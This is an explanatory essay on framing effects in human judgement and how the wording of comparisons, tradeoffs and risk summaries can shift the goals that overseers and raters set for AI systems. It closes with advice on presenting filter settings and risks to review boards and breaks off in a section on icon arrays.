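# Framing effects in specifying objectives for AI systems

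## What framing effects are and where they enter the setting of goals

A framing effect is a change in choice or judgement caused by how the options are described rather than what they contain. Psychologists have studied these effects since the early 1980s, mostly with short written problems about money, health and lives. Framing effects matter for artificial intelligence because people set the goals of AI systems by making choices of this kind. They pick the better of two answers, decide how much error to accept in return for usefulness, and write rules. An overseer is anyone whose choices set, correct or approve what an AI system does. When an overseer's choice depends on phrasing, whoever phrased the question has set part of the goal, usually without meaning to.

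The standard example is a problem about an epidemic. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one that offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72%. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes counted in deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option.

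Saving 200 people out of 600 leaves 400 dead, so on the usual reading, which some researchers dispute, both groups faced the same two programmes. The first group read a gain wording, which describes an outcome by what people keep or achieve. The second read a loss wording, which describes it by what they lose or miss. The wording gap is the share choosing an option under one wording minus the share choosing it under the other, here 50 percentage points. Each student saw only one version, so nobody observed an individual choosing differently under the two wordings. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have taken the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other.

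Both programmes save 200 lives on average, and a person can reasonably prefer certainty or be willing to gamble. The reversal is the problem because it breaks description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same choice. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) counted invariance among the criteria of rational choice. They had illustrated it in 1981 with two neighbouring mountains, whose apparent order of height should not change when the viewer moves.

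### Kinds of framing

Many framing studies do not test description invariance. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, follows the political scientist James Druckman in separating equivalence framing from emphasis framing. In equivalence framing, the two descriptions imply each other, as "90% survive" and "10% die" do. In emphasis framing, they stress different considerations about the same matter. Druckman's example is government help for the poor, which can be presented as a humanitarian act or as a problem of public spending. Someone who supports it under the first description and opposes it under the second has received different reasons and need not be inconsistent. An AI company uses emphasis framing when it presents the same content filter as child protection to one audience and as a limit on speech to another. The distinction matters when reading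 the literature because, in a count of 380 papers from 1997 to 2007 that Kühberger cites, about 60% used emphasis framing and only about 20% used equivalence framing.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has argued that it can be rational to value the same thing differently under two descriptions, even while knowing that the descriptions are equivalent. His example is Agamemnon, who can see killing his daughter as obeying a goddess or as murder. Kühberger doubts that this argument applies to a project described as having either a 70% chance of success or a 30% chance of failure. Most of the numbers that overseers deal with seem closer to the project example than to Agamemnon's choice.

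*All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) distinguishes three types of equivalence framing task, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which the options differ in risk and the wording presents outcomes as gains or as losses. Suppose a coding agent has 600 known faults shortly before release. The team can apply a patch that is certain to fix 200, or retrain the agent, with a one-third chance of fixing all of them and a two-thirds chance of fixing none. Someone writing a memo about the choice can say that the patch "fixes 200 faults" or that it "leaves 400 faults".

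Attribute framing describes one property of one thing in favourable or unfavourable terms, with no gamble involved. Shoppers rate ground beef more highly when the label says 80% lean than when it says 20% fat. Similarly, a developer could say that a safety classifier "catches 97% of malicious requests" or that it "misses 3%". A common explanation is that a favourable word brings favourable associations to mind, and these influence the rating.

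Goal framing concerns persuasion. The speaker wants someone to do a particular thing and describes either the benefit of doing it or the cost of not doing it. A lab might tell its staff that reviewing an agent's logs raises the chance of catching sabotage early, or that skipping the review lowers that chance. Both messages recommend the same act, and the experimenter asks which one works better. (The "goal" in the name is the speaker's. It has no special connection with the goals of AI systems.)

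### Prospect theory and the disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. In the older expected utility theory, a person multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products. In prospect theory, people instead judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and they replace its probability with a decision weight, which is too high for small chances and too low for moderate and large ones. The value function, which turns gains and losses into subjective value, flattens as gains or losses grow, so the step from 10 to 20 dollars feels larger than the step from 110 to 120, whether the money is gained or lost. The function is also steeper for losses than for gains.

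Kühberger gives the form that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992, with the median values from their participants:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 produces the flattening, and the loss factor of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. Both can be applied to the disease problem with the probabilities left unweighted. The gain wording sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so each survivor counts as a gain. Saving 200 people for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106. A one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 278, or about 93, so the sure option has the higher value. The loss wording sets the reference point at no deaths, so each death counts as a loss. Four hundred certain deaths are worth about −439, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth two-thirds of −627, or about −418, so the gamble has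 the higher value.

Loss aversion, that extra weight on losses, does not affect the choices in this calculation, although it is often given as the short explanation of framing. The factor of 2.25 multiplies both options under the loss wording, so it cancels out of the comparison. Replacing it with 1.955, the average in a meta-analysis of more than 600 estimates that Kühberger cites, would not change any choice. The choices result from the curvature of the value function, which makes the sure gain better than the gamble by only about 14% and the sure loss worse than the gamble by only about 5%. According to Tversky and Kahneman, the decision weights favor the same choices, because people underweight a two-thirds chance of disaster.

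Prospect theory's explanation has several gaps. It relies on a reference point but does not specify where that point lies. Tversky and Kahneman thought that the frame a person adopts depends partly on the wording and partly on the person's norms, habits and character. An overseer judging a new model's error rate might compare it with zero errors or with the error rate of the model already in use, and the same figure is a loss in the first case and possibly a gain in the second. The theory also does not cover attribute framing, where there is no risk to evaluate. Finally, it does not account for error in people's choices. Taken literally, it predicts that everyone will choose the sure option when outcomes are framed as gains and the risky option when they are framed as losses, but about a quarter of people in each of the classic experimental groups chose otherwise.

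A more damaging result came from deleting the part of the gamble in which nothing happens. In the formula, a chance that nobody is saved adds exactly zero, so deleting the phrase should make no difference. Kühberger and Carmen Tanner tested this in 2010 with four problems about environmental hazards. With the full text, 30% of participants gambled under the gain wording and 61% under the loss wording. Without the zero part, the figures were 52% and 48%, and the effect disappeared. When they kept the zero part and deleted the other half of the gamble, the figures were 23% and 78%. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China and confirmed the main findings.

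Those results fit fuzzy-trace theory better. It holds that people reduce numbers to a gist, such as "some people live" against "some live or none do", and choose on that basis. Without the zero part, both options have the same gist. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 81 variants of the comparison on samples of 906 and 521 people. Gist, or the balance of good and bad news in each description, explained much of the variation, but a considerable framing effect remained after they had balanced the descriptions. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, ran the experiment again with 1,697 people and still found an effect. Kühberger concludes that a single correct theory of risky-choice framing probably does not exist. Someone designing a question can therefore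 predict the direction of the effect fairly well in the classic format, but may not be able to predict the effect of a small edit to the text.

### How well the effect replicates

The 1981 percentages came from a few hundred students in classrooms. The effect has since replicated, though at a smaller size, while many famous findings from such samples have failed to replicate. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the first Many Labs project, ran the disease problem and a dozen other tests on 36 samples totalling 6,344 people (25 samples from the United States and 11 from elsewhere). They dropped the word "Asian" from the original description of the disease and named each participant's own country. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in an atlas of replications, gives the result as d = 0.60, where Cohen's d is the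 difference between two groups in standard deviations. Kühberger translates 0.60 as roughly the difference between a 36% and a 64% success rate.

The same atlas counts the second project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), as a further success, but it tested another of the 1981 paper's problems and found a smaller effect than the original. In this problem, a shopper is buying a cheap item and an expensive one and can save $5 by travelling 20 minutes to another branch. In 1981, 68% would make the trip when the saving was on the cheap item and 29% when it was on the expensive one. Among 7,228 people in the replication, the figures were 49% and 32% (d = 0.40), and the odds ratio had fallen from 4.96 to 2.06. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* (Li and Feldman, 2025) tried the shopping problem again with about 500 people and found almost no effect. Cramér's V,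 a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.07, compared with 0.38 in the original. In the same survey, a problem that set risky gains against risky losses produced an effect almost as strong as the original, at 0.41 compared with 0.44. The framing effect for risky gains and losses therefore seems robust, but this is not evidence that every effect called a framing effect is.

Meta-analyses of risky-choice framing agree with the first Many Labs project more closely than one might expect. Kühberger's 1998 analysis pooled more than 200 effects from about 30,000 participants and found d = 0.31. When he and Alexander Steiger repeated it 20 years later with a correction for unpublished failures, the estimate rose to 0.52. A survey during the COVID-19 pandemic put the disease problem to over 100,000 people in 49 countries and found an effect of 0.61 on Cohen's h, a closely related scale.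 The original 72% and 22% come to about 1.05 on that scale, so the effect today is a little over half the size it was in the first students. An analysis of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem found that 63% chose the sure option under the gain wording and 41% under the loss wording, a gap of 22 points. Another team varied the subject matter, numbers, probabilities and layout, and found an average gap of about 26 points. Effects still range from d = 0.16 to d = 0.91 depending on how the experimenters set up the task.

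Not every study has found a framing effect. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reasoned that people living through an epidemic would take the problem more seriously than students had. In the autumn of 2020 he asked 1,000 American survey respondents to imagine running their state's pandemic policy, where lifting all restrictions would lead to 600 deaths a week. They then chose between two ways of loosening the rules. Responses to the two wordings differed by about 5 points, which was not statistically significant. He estimated that the data were about three times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did.

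Gaines's own data suggest that high stakes do not remove the framing effect. The gap was about 20 points among the 134 respondents who knew someone who had died of the disease and about 6 among those who did not, though the 20-point gap was also not significant in so small a group. His gain wording also repeated the total, "200 of those 600 people", which may have made the arithmetic easier to see. Most of the 11 other estimates he collected from 2020 were at least as large as the Many Labs figure, though none matched the original.

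The evidence for framing effects is weaker outside risky choice, and there is almost none for goal framing. Large reviews of persuasive messages found an effect of about d = 0.10, and an analysis of 24 randomised trials on cancer prevention and detection found that loss wording had some short-run benefit for detection but none for attitudes or intentions. Attribute framing has more support but few meta-analyses. The only one Kühberger knew of, on food, found a large effect on attitudes (d = 0.82) and almost none on intentions (d = 0.05). Moral judgement is closer to what many raters of AI systems do. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* pooled 146 experiments on it with 49,564 participants and found an effect of d = 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias.

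Researchers have also looked for people who resist framing, with little success. Thinking style shows no consistent relation to susceptibility, and skill with numbers makes only a small difference, so an organisation probably cannot solve the problem through its choice of overseers.

### Where wording meets a human choice

Choices shape AI systems most directly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers begin with a model that already writes fluently. They show raters, who are people paid or asked to judge outputs, two answers to the same request and record which one each rater prefers. They use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the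 probability rises as a increases relative to b. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developers then train the first model towards answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The scores learned from raters' choices serve as the goal, so nobody has to write one down.

Suppose raters compare a cautious plan with a risky one of equal expected benefit, and they split as people do on average in problems like the disease problem. If the plans are described by what the user keeps, 63% of raters prefer the cautious plan, and the reward model will score it about 0.53 higher than the risky one. If they are described by what the user loses, 41% prefer the cautious plan, and it scores about 0.36 lower. Further training would then push the system towards caution in the first case and towards gambling in the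 second. These percentages come from problems about health and money, and the gap may be larger or smaller among raters of AI outputs. The effect does appear among online workers, whom developers often recruit as raters. *Online panels in social science research* reports that 73.7% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk chose the sure option under the gain wording of the disease problem, compared with 41.0% under the loss wording. About a quarter of the workers had seen the problem before, but this made no difference to the size of the effect.

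Wording can affect a goal at five points. One is comparing outputs, and another is setting a tradeoff, for instance between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. In setting a tradeoff, how decisions are grouped can matter as much as how they are worded. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Just 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, a better result whatever happens. When 86 other people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. A company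 could make the same mistake if it sets its tolerance for needless refusals in one meeting and its tolerance for harmful answers in another.

A risk limit, the chance of some harm that people are prepared to accept, can depend on where the description starts. In another of the 1981 problems, participants had a 75% chance of leaving a game with nothing. They had to choose in advance whether, if they stayed in, they would get a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and 74% chose the $30. Another group saw the same prospects described as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30. Limits on AI risk often have this two-stage form, giving the chance of serious harm if monitoring has already failed rather than the chance of serious harm overall.

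Someone who writes a rule has to word it as a permission or a prohibition. In a 1941 American survey, 62% of respondents said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* included this question and found a larger effect than the original. A developer who asks a panel of the public what an assistant should be "allowed" to do may therefore get stricter rules than one who asks what it should be "forbidden" to do.

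Framing enters last when an overseer acts on a system's advice, since the system words the options from which the overseer chooses. A model that recommends a treatment or a software release date has to describe the risks in one wording or another. Expertise gives little protection against this. Tversky and Kahneman found their reversal among university faculty and physicians as well as students. Gaines reports Kahneman's later recollection that Tversky got the same result from public-health officials, who responded with "embarrassed silence" when told of their inconsistency.

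## Checking that two wordings say the same thing

If two versions of a question carry different information, answering them differently is not an error. Anyone comparing wordings should therefore check that they are equivalent before collecting answers. This step is easy to skip. According to *Framing Matters* (2026), research on language models tends to confuse framing with persuasion and with changes in the facts. Psychologists have even disputed whether the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent.

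### Does "200" mean exactly 200?

Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, calls the subtraction that makes the two versions of the disease problem look equivalent "proof by arithmetic". He objects that it works only if readers take the numbers as exact, which people often don't in ordinary speech. Someone who says "I have twenty dollars" when a friend asks for the taxi fare may well have thirty. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, and "400 people will die" means at least 400, then the sure option saves 200 or more under the gain wording and 200 or fewer under the loss wording. A reader could then sensibly choose the sure option under the gain wording and the gamble under the loss wording.

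Mandel tested this in 2014 with a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region. After participants had chosen, he asked how they had read the number in the sure option. Of the participants, 64% had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among people who had read "at least". When Mandel expanded the sure option to account for all 600 people, only 24% read "at least" and 59% read "exactly", and the framing had no effect on choices.

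The order of the questions weakens this evidence. Yeo's *Framing effects from misleading implicatures* reports the criticism that participants may have picked whichever reading made their earlier choice look reasonable. Writing "exactly" into the options is a cleaner test. Mandel also did this, with about 38 people in each group. Under the original text, 58% chose the sure option with the gain wording and 26% with the loss wording. With "exactly" added, the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved from 32 points to 16, but in groups this small the reduction could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.29).

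In *Exactly* (2013), a post on their blog Data Colada, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the procedure with about 98 Mechanical Turk participants in each group. They found a strong framing effect with "exactly" in the text (p < 0.001). Mandel had put more weight on his result from a continuous scale of preference, but that did not replicate either. Simmons and Nelson's colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a yearly classroom demonstration. In the two latest classes, 250 students in all, 63% chose the sure option under the gain wording and 25% under the loss wording.

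Completing the sure option makes more difference than adding "exactly". In DeKay's large experiment, people took the gamble in 23.8% of choices under the classic gain wording and 47.5% under the classic loss wording. When both options were complete, they took it in 25.0% and 34.9%, so the gap fell from about 24 points to 10. In DeKay's best-fitting model, the remaining gap comes from how people read negations. They seem to find "400 people will not be saved" less bad than "no people will be saved", so even a complete sure option sounds slightly positive under the gain wording and, by the same logic, slightly negative under the loss wording.

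The "at least" reading probably explains some people's choices, but the framing effect does not depend on it. The reading is also implausible for bets with stated sums of money, which produce framing effects too. It is still easy to guard against. Yeo argues that doctors should write "exactly" or state both halves of an outcome, because a reasonable suspicion of misleading patients is enough reason to add a word or two. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) followed similar advice from Mandel and gave each amount as both a number and a fraction, as in "exactly one-third ($200)".

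Knowing the reason for a number also affects how people read it. When Mandel's text explained that only 200 vaccines were available, 71% of participants took "200 will be saved" to mean at most 200. An AI developer might report that staff "will review 200 of the 600 flagged conversations". Readers who know the team is short-staffed will probably take 200 as a maximum, while others may take it as a minimum.

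### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Two descriptions with exact numbers can still differ in what a listener learns from them. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, separate logical equivalence, in which each description implies the other, from information equivalence, in which a listener can also infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. A half-full cup is always a half-empty cup, but people are more likely to say "half empty" if the cup started out full. Hearing "half empty" is therefore evidence about what was in the cup before. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage. What leaks in this case is the speaker's reference point, meaning the level that the speaker treats as initial, usual or expected. (This is not the reference point of prospect theory, which belongs to the person choosing.)

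The experimenters measured this by having each participant roll a die six times and describe the result. Some dice had five white sides and one black side, and others had the colours reversed. The dice were secretly weighted so that either kind could produce an even split. Among participants who rolled three blacks and three whites, 83% described the result by how often black came up if black was the rare colour on their die, compared with 36% if it was the common one.

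A listener can use Bayes' rule to infer from these figures which colour was rare. Suppose that half of all dice are mostly black and that the listener hears only "black came up three times out of six". The probability that black was the rare colour rises from 0.50 to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 0.70. If the speaker mentions white instead, it falls to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 0.21. The two reports are logically equivalent, but a listener who treated them as interchangeable would ignore evidence about which colour was rare.

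Listeners pick up such clues. In another experiment, participants who did not know its purpose had a full cup of water and an empty one. They poured water from one to the other, then placed one cup on a marked square. Those asked for "a half-empty cup" were more likely than those asked for "a half-full cup" to choose the one that had started full. Wording can also reveal a speaker's opinion, so a favourable wording can act as an implicit recommendation. Sher and McKenzie gave people a background story in which a research team was either brilliant or hopeless, and asked them to describe the team's record to a supervisor. The record was the same in both stories, but people were much more likely to report the brilliant team's success rate than the hopeless team's.

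Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect by themselves. They divided 414 students into three sets:

- The first set rated a basketball player who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. The average ratings were 4.93 and 3.42 out of 10.
- The second set read the same descriptions and estimated how a typical player performs. Those who had read "made" thought that a typical player makes 42% of shots, and those who had read "missed" thought 49%.
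- In the third set, everyone read that the player "made 40% of his shots and missed 60%", together with one estimate from the second set. They rated him 5.50 if the estimate came from someone who had read "made", and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed".

The third set showed a framing effect although nobody in it had seen a one-sided description of the player. In a follow-up experiment, people who knew basketball well showed a much smaller effect for the player, but the choice between survival and mortality rates affected them as much as everyone else. They presumably knew what typical shooting looks like and didn't need to guess it from the wording. An overseer who knows the usual error rate of comparable models should likewise have less to infer from "catches 97%" or "misses 3%".

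There is less evidence that leakage explains framing effects in risky choices. Sher and McKenzie gave people complete descriptions of the programmes in the disease problem, asked which one they preferred, and then had them describe both to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But participants mostly gave both the good and the bad outcome of the gamble, whereas the classic problem uses one wording throughout. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, accept that nobody has yet shown why a gain wording for both options should favour the sure one. Leakage is therefore a good explanation of attribute framing, but its role in the disease problem is still a conjecture.

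Leakage also justifies reacting to a wording only when somebody chose that wording based on the facts. When an experiment assigns wordings at random, readers learn nothing about the facts from the wording. The same is true of a dashboard that always reports refusals rather than answers. Readers who take its wording as a bad sign are mistaken, although the same inference is sensible in other settings.

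### Is it irrational to respond to wording?

The case for description invariance starts from the idea that a choice is about outcomes, and rewording the options does not change who lives or dies. The economist Kenneth Arrow called the requirement extensionality, and Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1986 that it is so basic that theories of choice usually assume it without stating it. They concluded that no theory could both describe how people choose and set a standard for choosing well, because an accurate description has to include framing effects, which a standard cannot permit.

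Inconsistency can also leave people worse off, as in Tversky and Kahneman's paired bets, where most people ended up with the worse combination. McKenzie and colleagues, who defend most framing effects, concede that their arguments don't answer this objection, but they doubt that such carefully balanced choices are common outside the laboratory.

They argue that invariance rests on two assumptions. The first is that the wording carries no relevant information, which is often false because the choice of wording leaks information. The second is that a rational person's preferences are complete, so that for any two options the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an overseer thinks a harmful answer is between two and three times as bad as a needless refusal, and cannot be more precise. Compared with model A, model B gives 10 fewer harmful answers and 25 more needless refusals.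 Avoiding 10 harmful answers is worth between 20 and 30 needless refusals, so the overseer's values do not determine which model is better. The overseer is not indifferent either. If the models were exactly tied, any slight improvement to B would make it better, but reducing its extra refusals from 25 to 24 still leaves the question open. So an overseer who picks A under one wording and B under another has not chosen a worse model either time.

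By this argument, the overseer has made no error, but the wording can still do harm. When thousands of raters see the same template, its wording may push them all in the same direction on questions they are undecided about.

Bermúdez bases his defence of framing effects on conflicts between a person's values. He argues that someone with such a conflict should be able to consider a problem under several descriptions and reason about what each one highlights, and that their preferences may shift until they resolve the conflict. He applies this argument to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but does not use it to explain simple risky-choice effects.

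Commentators on Bermúdez's 2022 article disagreed about how far his defence reaches. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, would extend it even to many of the classic experiments, where moral reasons may explain the shifts. Flusberg, Thibodeau and Holmes (2022) thought Bermúdez had concentrated on the lone reasoner and neglected communication. They explain many framing effects by the ordinary inferences people make about what a speaker means. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, was unconvinced because he thought Bermúdez had given too little attention to whether the descriptions in these experiments are equivalent. If they are not, the experiments show neither that people are irrational nor that framing effects can be rational.

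Kahneman later proposed letting the decision maker judge whether two wordings are equivalent. People who have considered both versions and see no difference that would justify different choices are incoherent by their own standard if they choose differently. He and Tversky believed that most people wanted to be consistent, but they offered only anecdotes as evidence. In 1993, Deborah Frisch asked people who had just given inconsistent answers to the disease problem whether the two versions should be treated the same. In one experiment 69% said they should, and in another only 47% did.

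McKenzie and colleagues asked similar questions about ground beef. Participants rated beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. When the researchers then put the two descriptions side by side, 15% of participants changed their answers. Those who had originally given different ratings thought on average that doing so was slightly reasonable, while the rest thought it unreasonable. Arguments for and against invariance led only 2% to change their ratings. The researchers warn that this result may depend on how they worded the arguments, and they cite others who took a different approach and got rather different results.

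People are entitled to see one problem in two ways, and many defend doing so, but a deployed system has one refusal threshold, and somebody has to choose it. If two wordings carry the same information, the threshold should not depend on which one was on the form.

### The equivalence check

Suppose a developer could tell a review board either that "the model refuses 5% of ordinary requests" or that "the model answers 95% of ordinary requests". Four questions help establish whether a difference in the board's reaction would be a framing effect.

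1. **Does each statement imply the other?** Here they do only if every request ends in either an answer or a refusal. Models also ask for clarification, complete half of a task or time out. If this one refuses 5% and asks for clarification on another 3%, it answers 92%, and the second statement is false. The developer has to define both outcomes, sort every response into one of them and use the same set of requests for both figures.

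2. **Does either statement leave out the other half?** Both do, and "at least" readings would pull them apart: at least 5% refused could mean 8%, and at least 95% answered could mean 98%. It is safer to write that "of 1,000 ordinary requests, the model refused 50 and answered 950". "Exactly" suits a count from a finished test but not a prediction, since 50 refusals in 1,000 are compatible with a long-run rate of roughly 4% to 6%.

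3. **Does either wording imply a norm, a trend or a recommendation?** "Refuses 5%" suggests that refusals are higher than usual, or that the writer is unhappy with them. "Answers 95%" suggests the opposite. The remedy is to give the comparison openly, for instance that the previous model refused 80 of the same requests. The developer can test for leakage as Leong and colleagues did, by showing each wording to a different group and asking them to guess the previous model's rate. If the guesses differ, the wording is supplying information that the text should state.

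4. **Would a reader who has seen both still see a difference?** The developer can show the repaired statements side by side to people like the board's members and ask what, if anything, separates them. If they name a fact, the statements need more work. They may say instead that one makes them think of users turned away and the other of a tool that works. In that case the board should discuss how much each concern matters, because a comparison of wordings cannot settle it.

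The third question often needs the closest reading. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark for language models, distinguishes between the stance, the presupposed premise and the emphasis on some topic that a question's wording can carry. The word "ordinary" presupposes that the model ought to have answered. The premise does no harm to the comparison while both statements include it, but it would if one of them said "borderline" instead.

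Sentence structure can also imply a norm. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 597 people read a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. Some versions said that girls do as well as boys, which makes boys the standard, and others said that boys do as well as girls. Among the majority who later cited these sentences as an influence on their judgement, 51% thought boys were naturally better at maths after reading the first wording and 29% after the second. Among the other participants, the figures were 77% and 35%. Saying that a model is "as careful as a junior doctor" also makes the doctor the standard, and "junior doctors are as careful as the model" is not a neutral substitute.

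## Presenting options and risks to the people who decide

Suppose a review board has to choose between two settings of a filter that blocks harmful requests to an AI model. In a test on 10,000 requests, of which 100 were harmful, setting A stopped 90 of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked 198 others. Setting B stopped 97 and wrongly blocked 990. An engineer who favours B could write this summary for the board:

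> Setting B stops 97% of harmful requests. Setting A lets through more than three times as many.

An engineer who favours A could write:

> Setting A passes 98% of ordinary requests. Setting B wrongly blocks five times as many.

Both summaries are accurate, but nobody could work out one from the other, which makes this a case of emphasis framing. A board that would approve B after reading the first and A after reading the second has therefore let whoever wrote the summary decide, though it is not being inconsistent. Patients choosing between treatments face the same kind of tradeoff, and medical researchers have tested many of the remedies.

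### Stating both halves of each outcome

The simplest remedy is to describe each option in full, so that readers have nothing to fill in. DeKay's large experiment suggests how much omissions can change choices, even when the vocabulary stays the same. Participants made choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and different groups read different parts of the descriptions. To use the disease problem's numbers, one group read that the sure option would save 200 people and that the gamble had a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and they took the gamble in 11.3% of choices. Another group read that 400 people would not be saved under the sure option and that the gamble had a one-third chance of saving all 600, and they took it in 62.0% of choices. Both groups read about people being saved or not saved, and the underlying facts were the same. Participants who read the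 full description of both options took the gamble in 25.0% of choices.

DeKay found that complete descriptions shrank the gap between gain and loss wordings, whereas earlier studies had typically found that they removed it. Those studies usually had fewer than 100 people reading complete descriptions, while DeKay had 477. The remaining gap appeared whichever option came first on the page, and it was significant in three of the four scenarios.

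DeKay's complete descriptions each used one vocabulary, either "saved" and "not saved" or "die" and "do not die". A two-sided display uses both. Druckman tested one in 2001, describing the sure option as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappeared, though it is unclear whether the second outcome or the second vocabulary was responsible. In one sense the effect had to disappear, because when a description includes both wordings, the only other version left to compare is one with the order reversed.

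Readers do not always want to see the negative wording alongside the positive. The systematic review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* describes a small study of survival information in which 25 of 26 participants preferred positive wording and one preferred a mixture. People facing cancer have good reason to want encouragement, but a board choosing a filter for other people has much less reason to want it.

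Two-sided displays are also longer, and crowded pages cause errors too. In another experiment in the same review, people interpreted four survival charts more accurately when they saw them two at a time than all together. A long decision sheet could likewise present its comparisons one at a time. It should then show the combined result, since people who made Tversky and Kahneman's two bets separately usually ended up with the worse pair.

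Developers can apply the same repair to questions put to a language model. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tests this method, which is called canonicalization.

### Counts, denominators and relative risk

Counts are hard to compare when they come from groups of different sizes. Suppose one coding agent deleted files it should have kept in 5 of 100 test runs, and another did so in 20 of 800. The second agent is safer, at 2.5% against 5%, but 20 looks worse than 5. Psychologists call the tendency to compare the counts and overlook the group sizes denominator neglect. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health*, a review from 2012, describes tests of it on national samples in the United States and Germany, in which people judged treatments using figures from treated and untreated groups of different sizes. When every figure has the same denominator, readers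 don't have to correct for group size.

The usual advice is also to write counts and not percentages. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 article on explaining the risk of broken bones, recommends "X out of 100 people like you" on the grounds that people understand it more easily and that it names the group to which the figure applies. Counts are especially useful when one probability depends on another. A board might ask how often a request that setting A blocks is really harmful. With percentages, the answer requires Bayes' rule:

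(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.31

With counts, the board can see that 90 of the 288 requests A blocked were harmful, or about 31%. For B, 97 of the 1,087 blocked requests were harmful, or about 9%.

Even when the same denominator is used for both settings, the choice of denominator can favour one of them. Setting B wrongly blocks 10% of ordinary requests. If wrong blocks occur independently, someone who makes 20 ordinary requests a week has an 88% chance of at least one wrong block under B and a 33% chance under A. B's burden looks smaller when counted by request than by user. The board probably needs both figures, because each wrong block causes some harm, and a user who meets one every week may stop using the product.

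Relative risk distorts decisions in a different way, by hiding how much harm is at stake. Setting B lets through 3 harmful requests per 10,000 where A lets through 10, which is a relative fall of 70% and an absolute fall of 7 per 10,000. The relative fall would be the same if B let through 300 and A let through 1,000, so a board can't judge the amount of harm from it alone. Relative figures also have more emotional force. *Cardiovascular risk communication strategies in primary prevention*, a 2022 systematic review, includes a comparison in which people shown risk ratios thought their risk was higher, worried more and were more inclined to change how they lived than people shown percentages. That may help a doctor who is trying to persuade a smoker, but a safety team that presents every improvement as a ratio is also persuading its audience, even if it only means to inform them.

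Percentages also had modest results in that review. In one trial, 57% of people who received their risk as a percentage agreed that the information was clearer, against 29% of those who received only general education about risk factors. The two groups did not differ afterwards in blood pressure, smoking or use of medication. Another trial compared percentages with "heart age", which expresses risk as the age of a typical person with the same risk. After two weeks, 32% of people could recall their heart age and 16% their percentage, but those given a heart age found the result less credible. A vivid equivalent may therefore help a board that votes weeks after its briefing, provided the briefing also gives the plain figure.

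Medicine has rules for much of this. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards, a checklist for material that helps patients choose, include two requirements that are not specific to medicine. The material should use the same denominator and time period for every option, and it should give both positive and negative wordings, such as survival and death rates.

### Pictures of risk

An icon array is a grid of small figures, often 100, with the affected ones in a different colour, so the reader sees both how many are affected and how many are not. This matters because, as *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* (2021) notes, people overestimate a risk when they see only the number affected.

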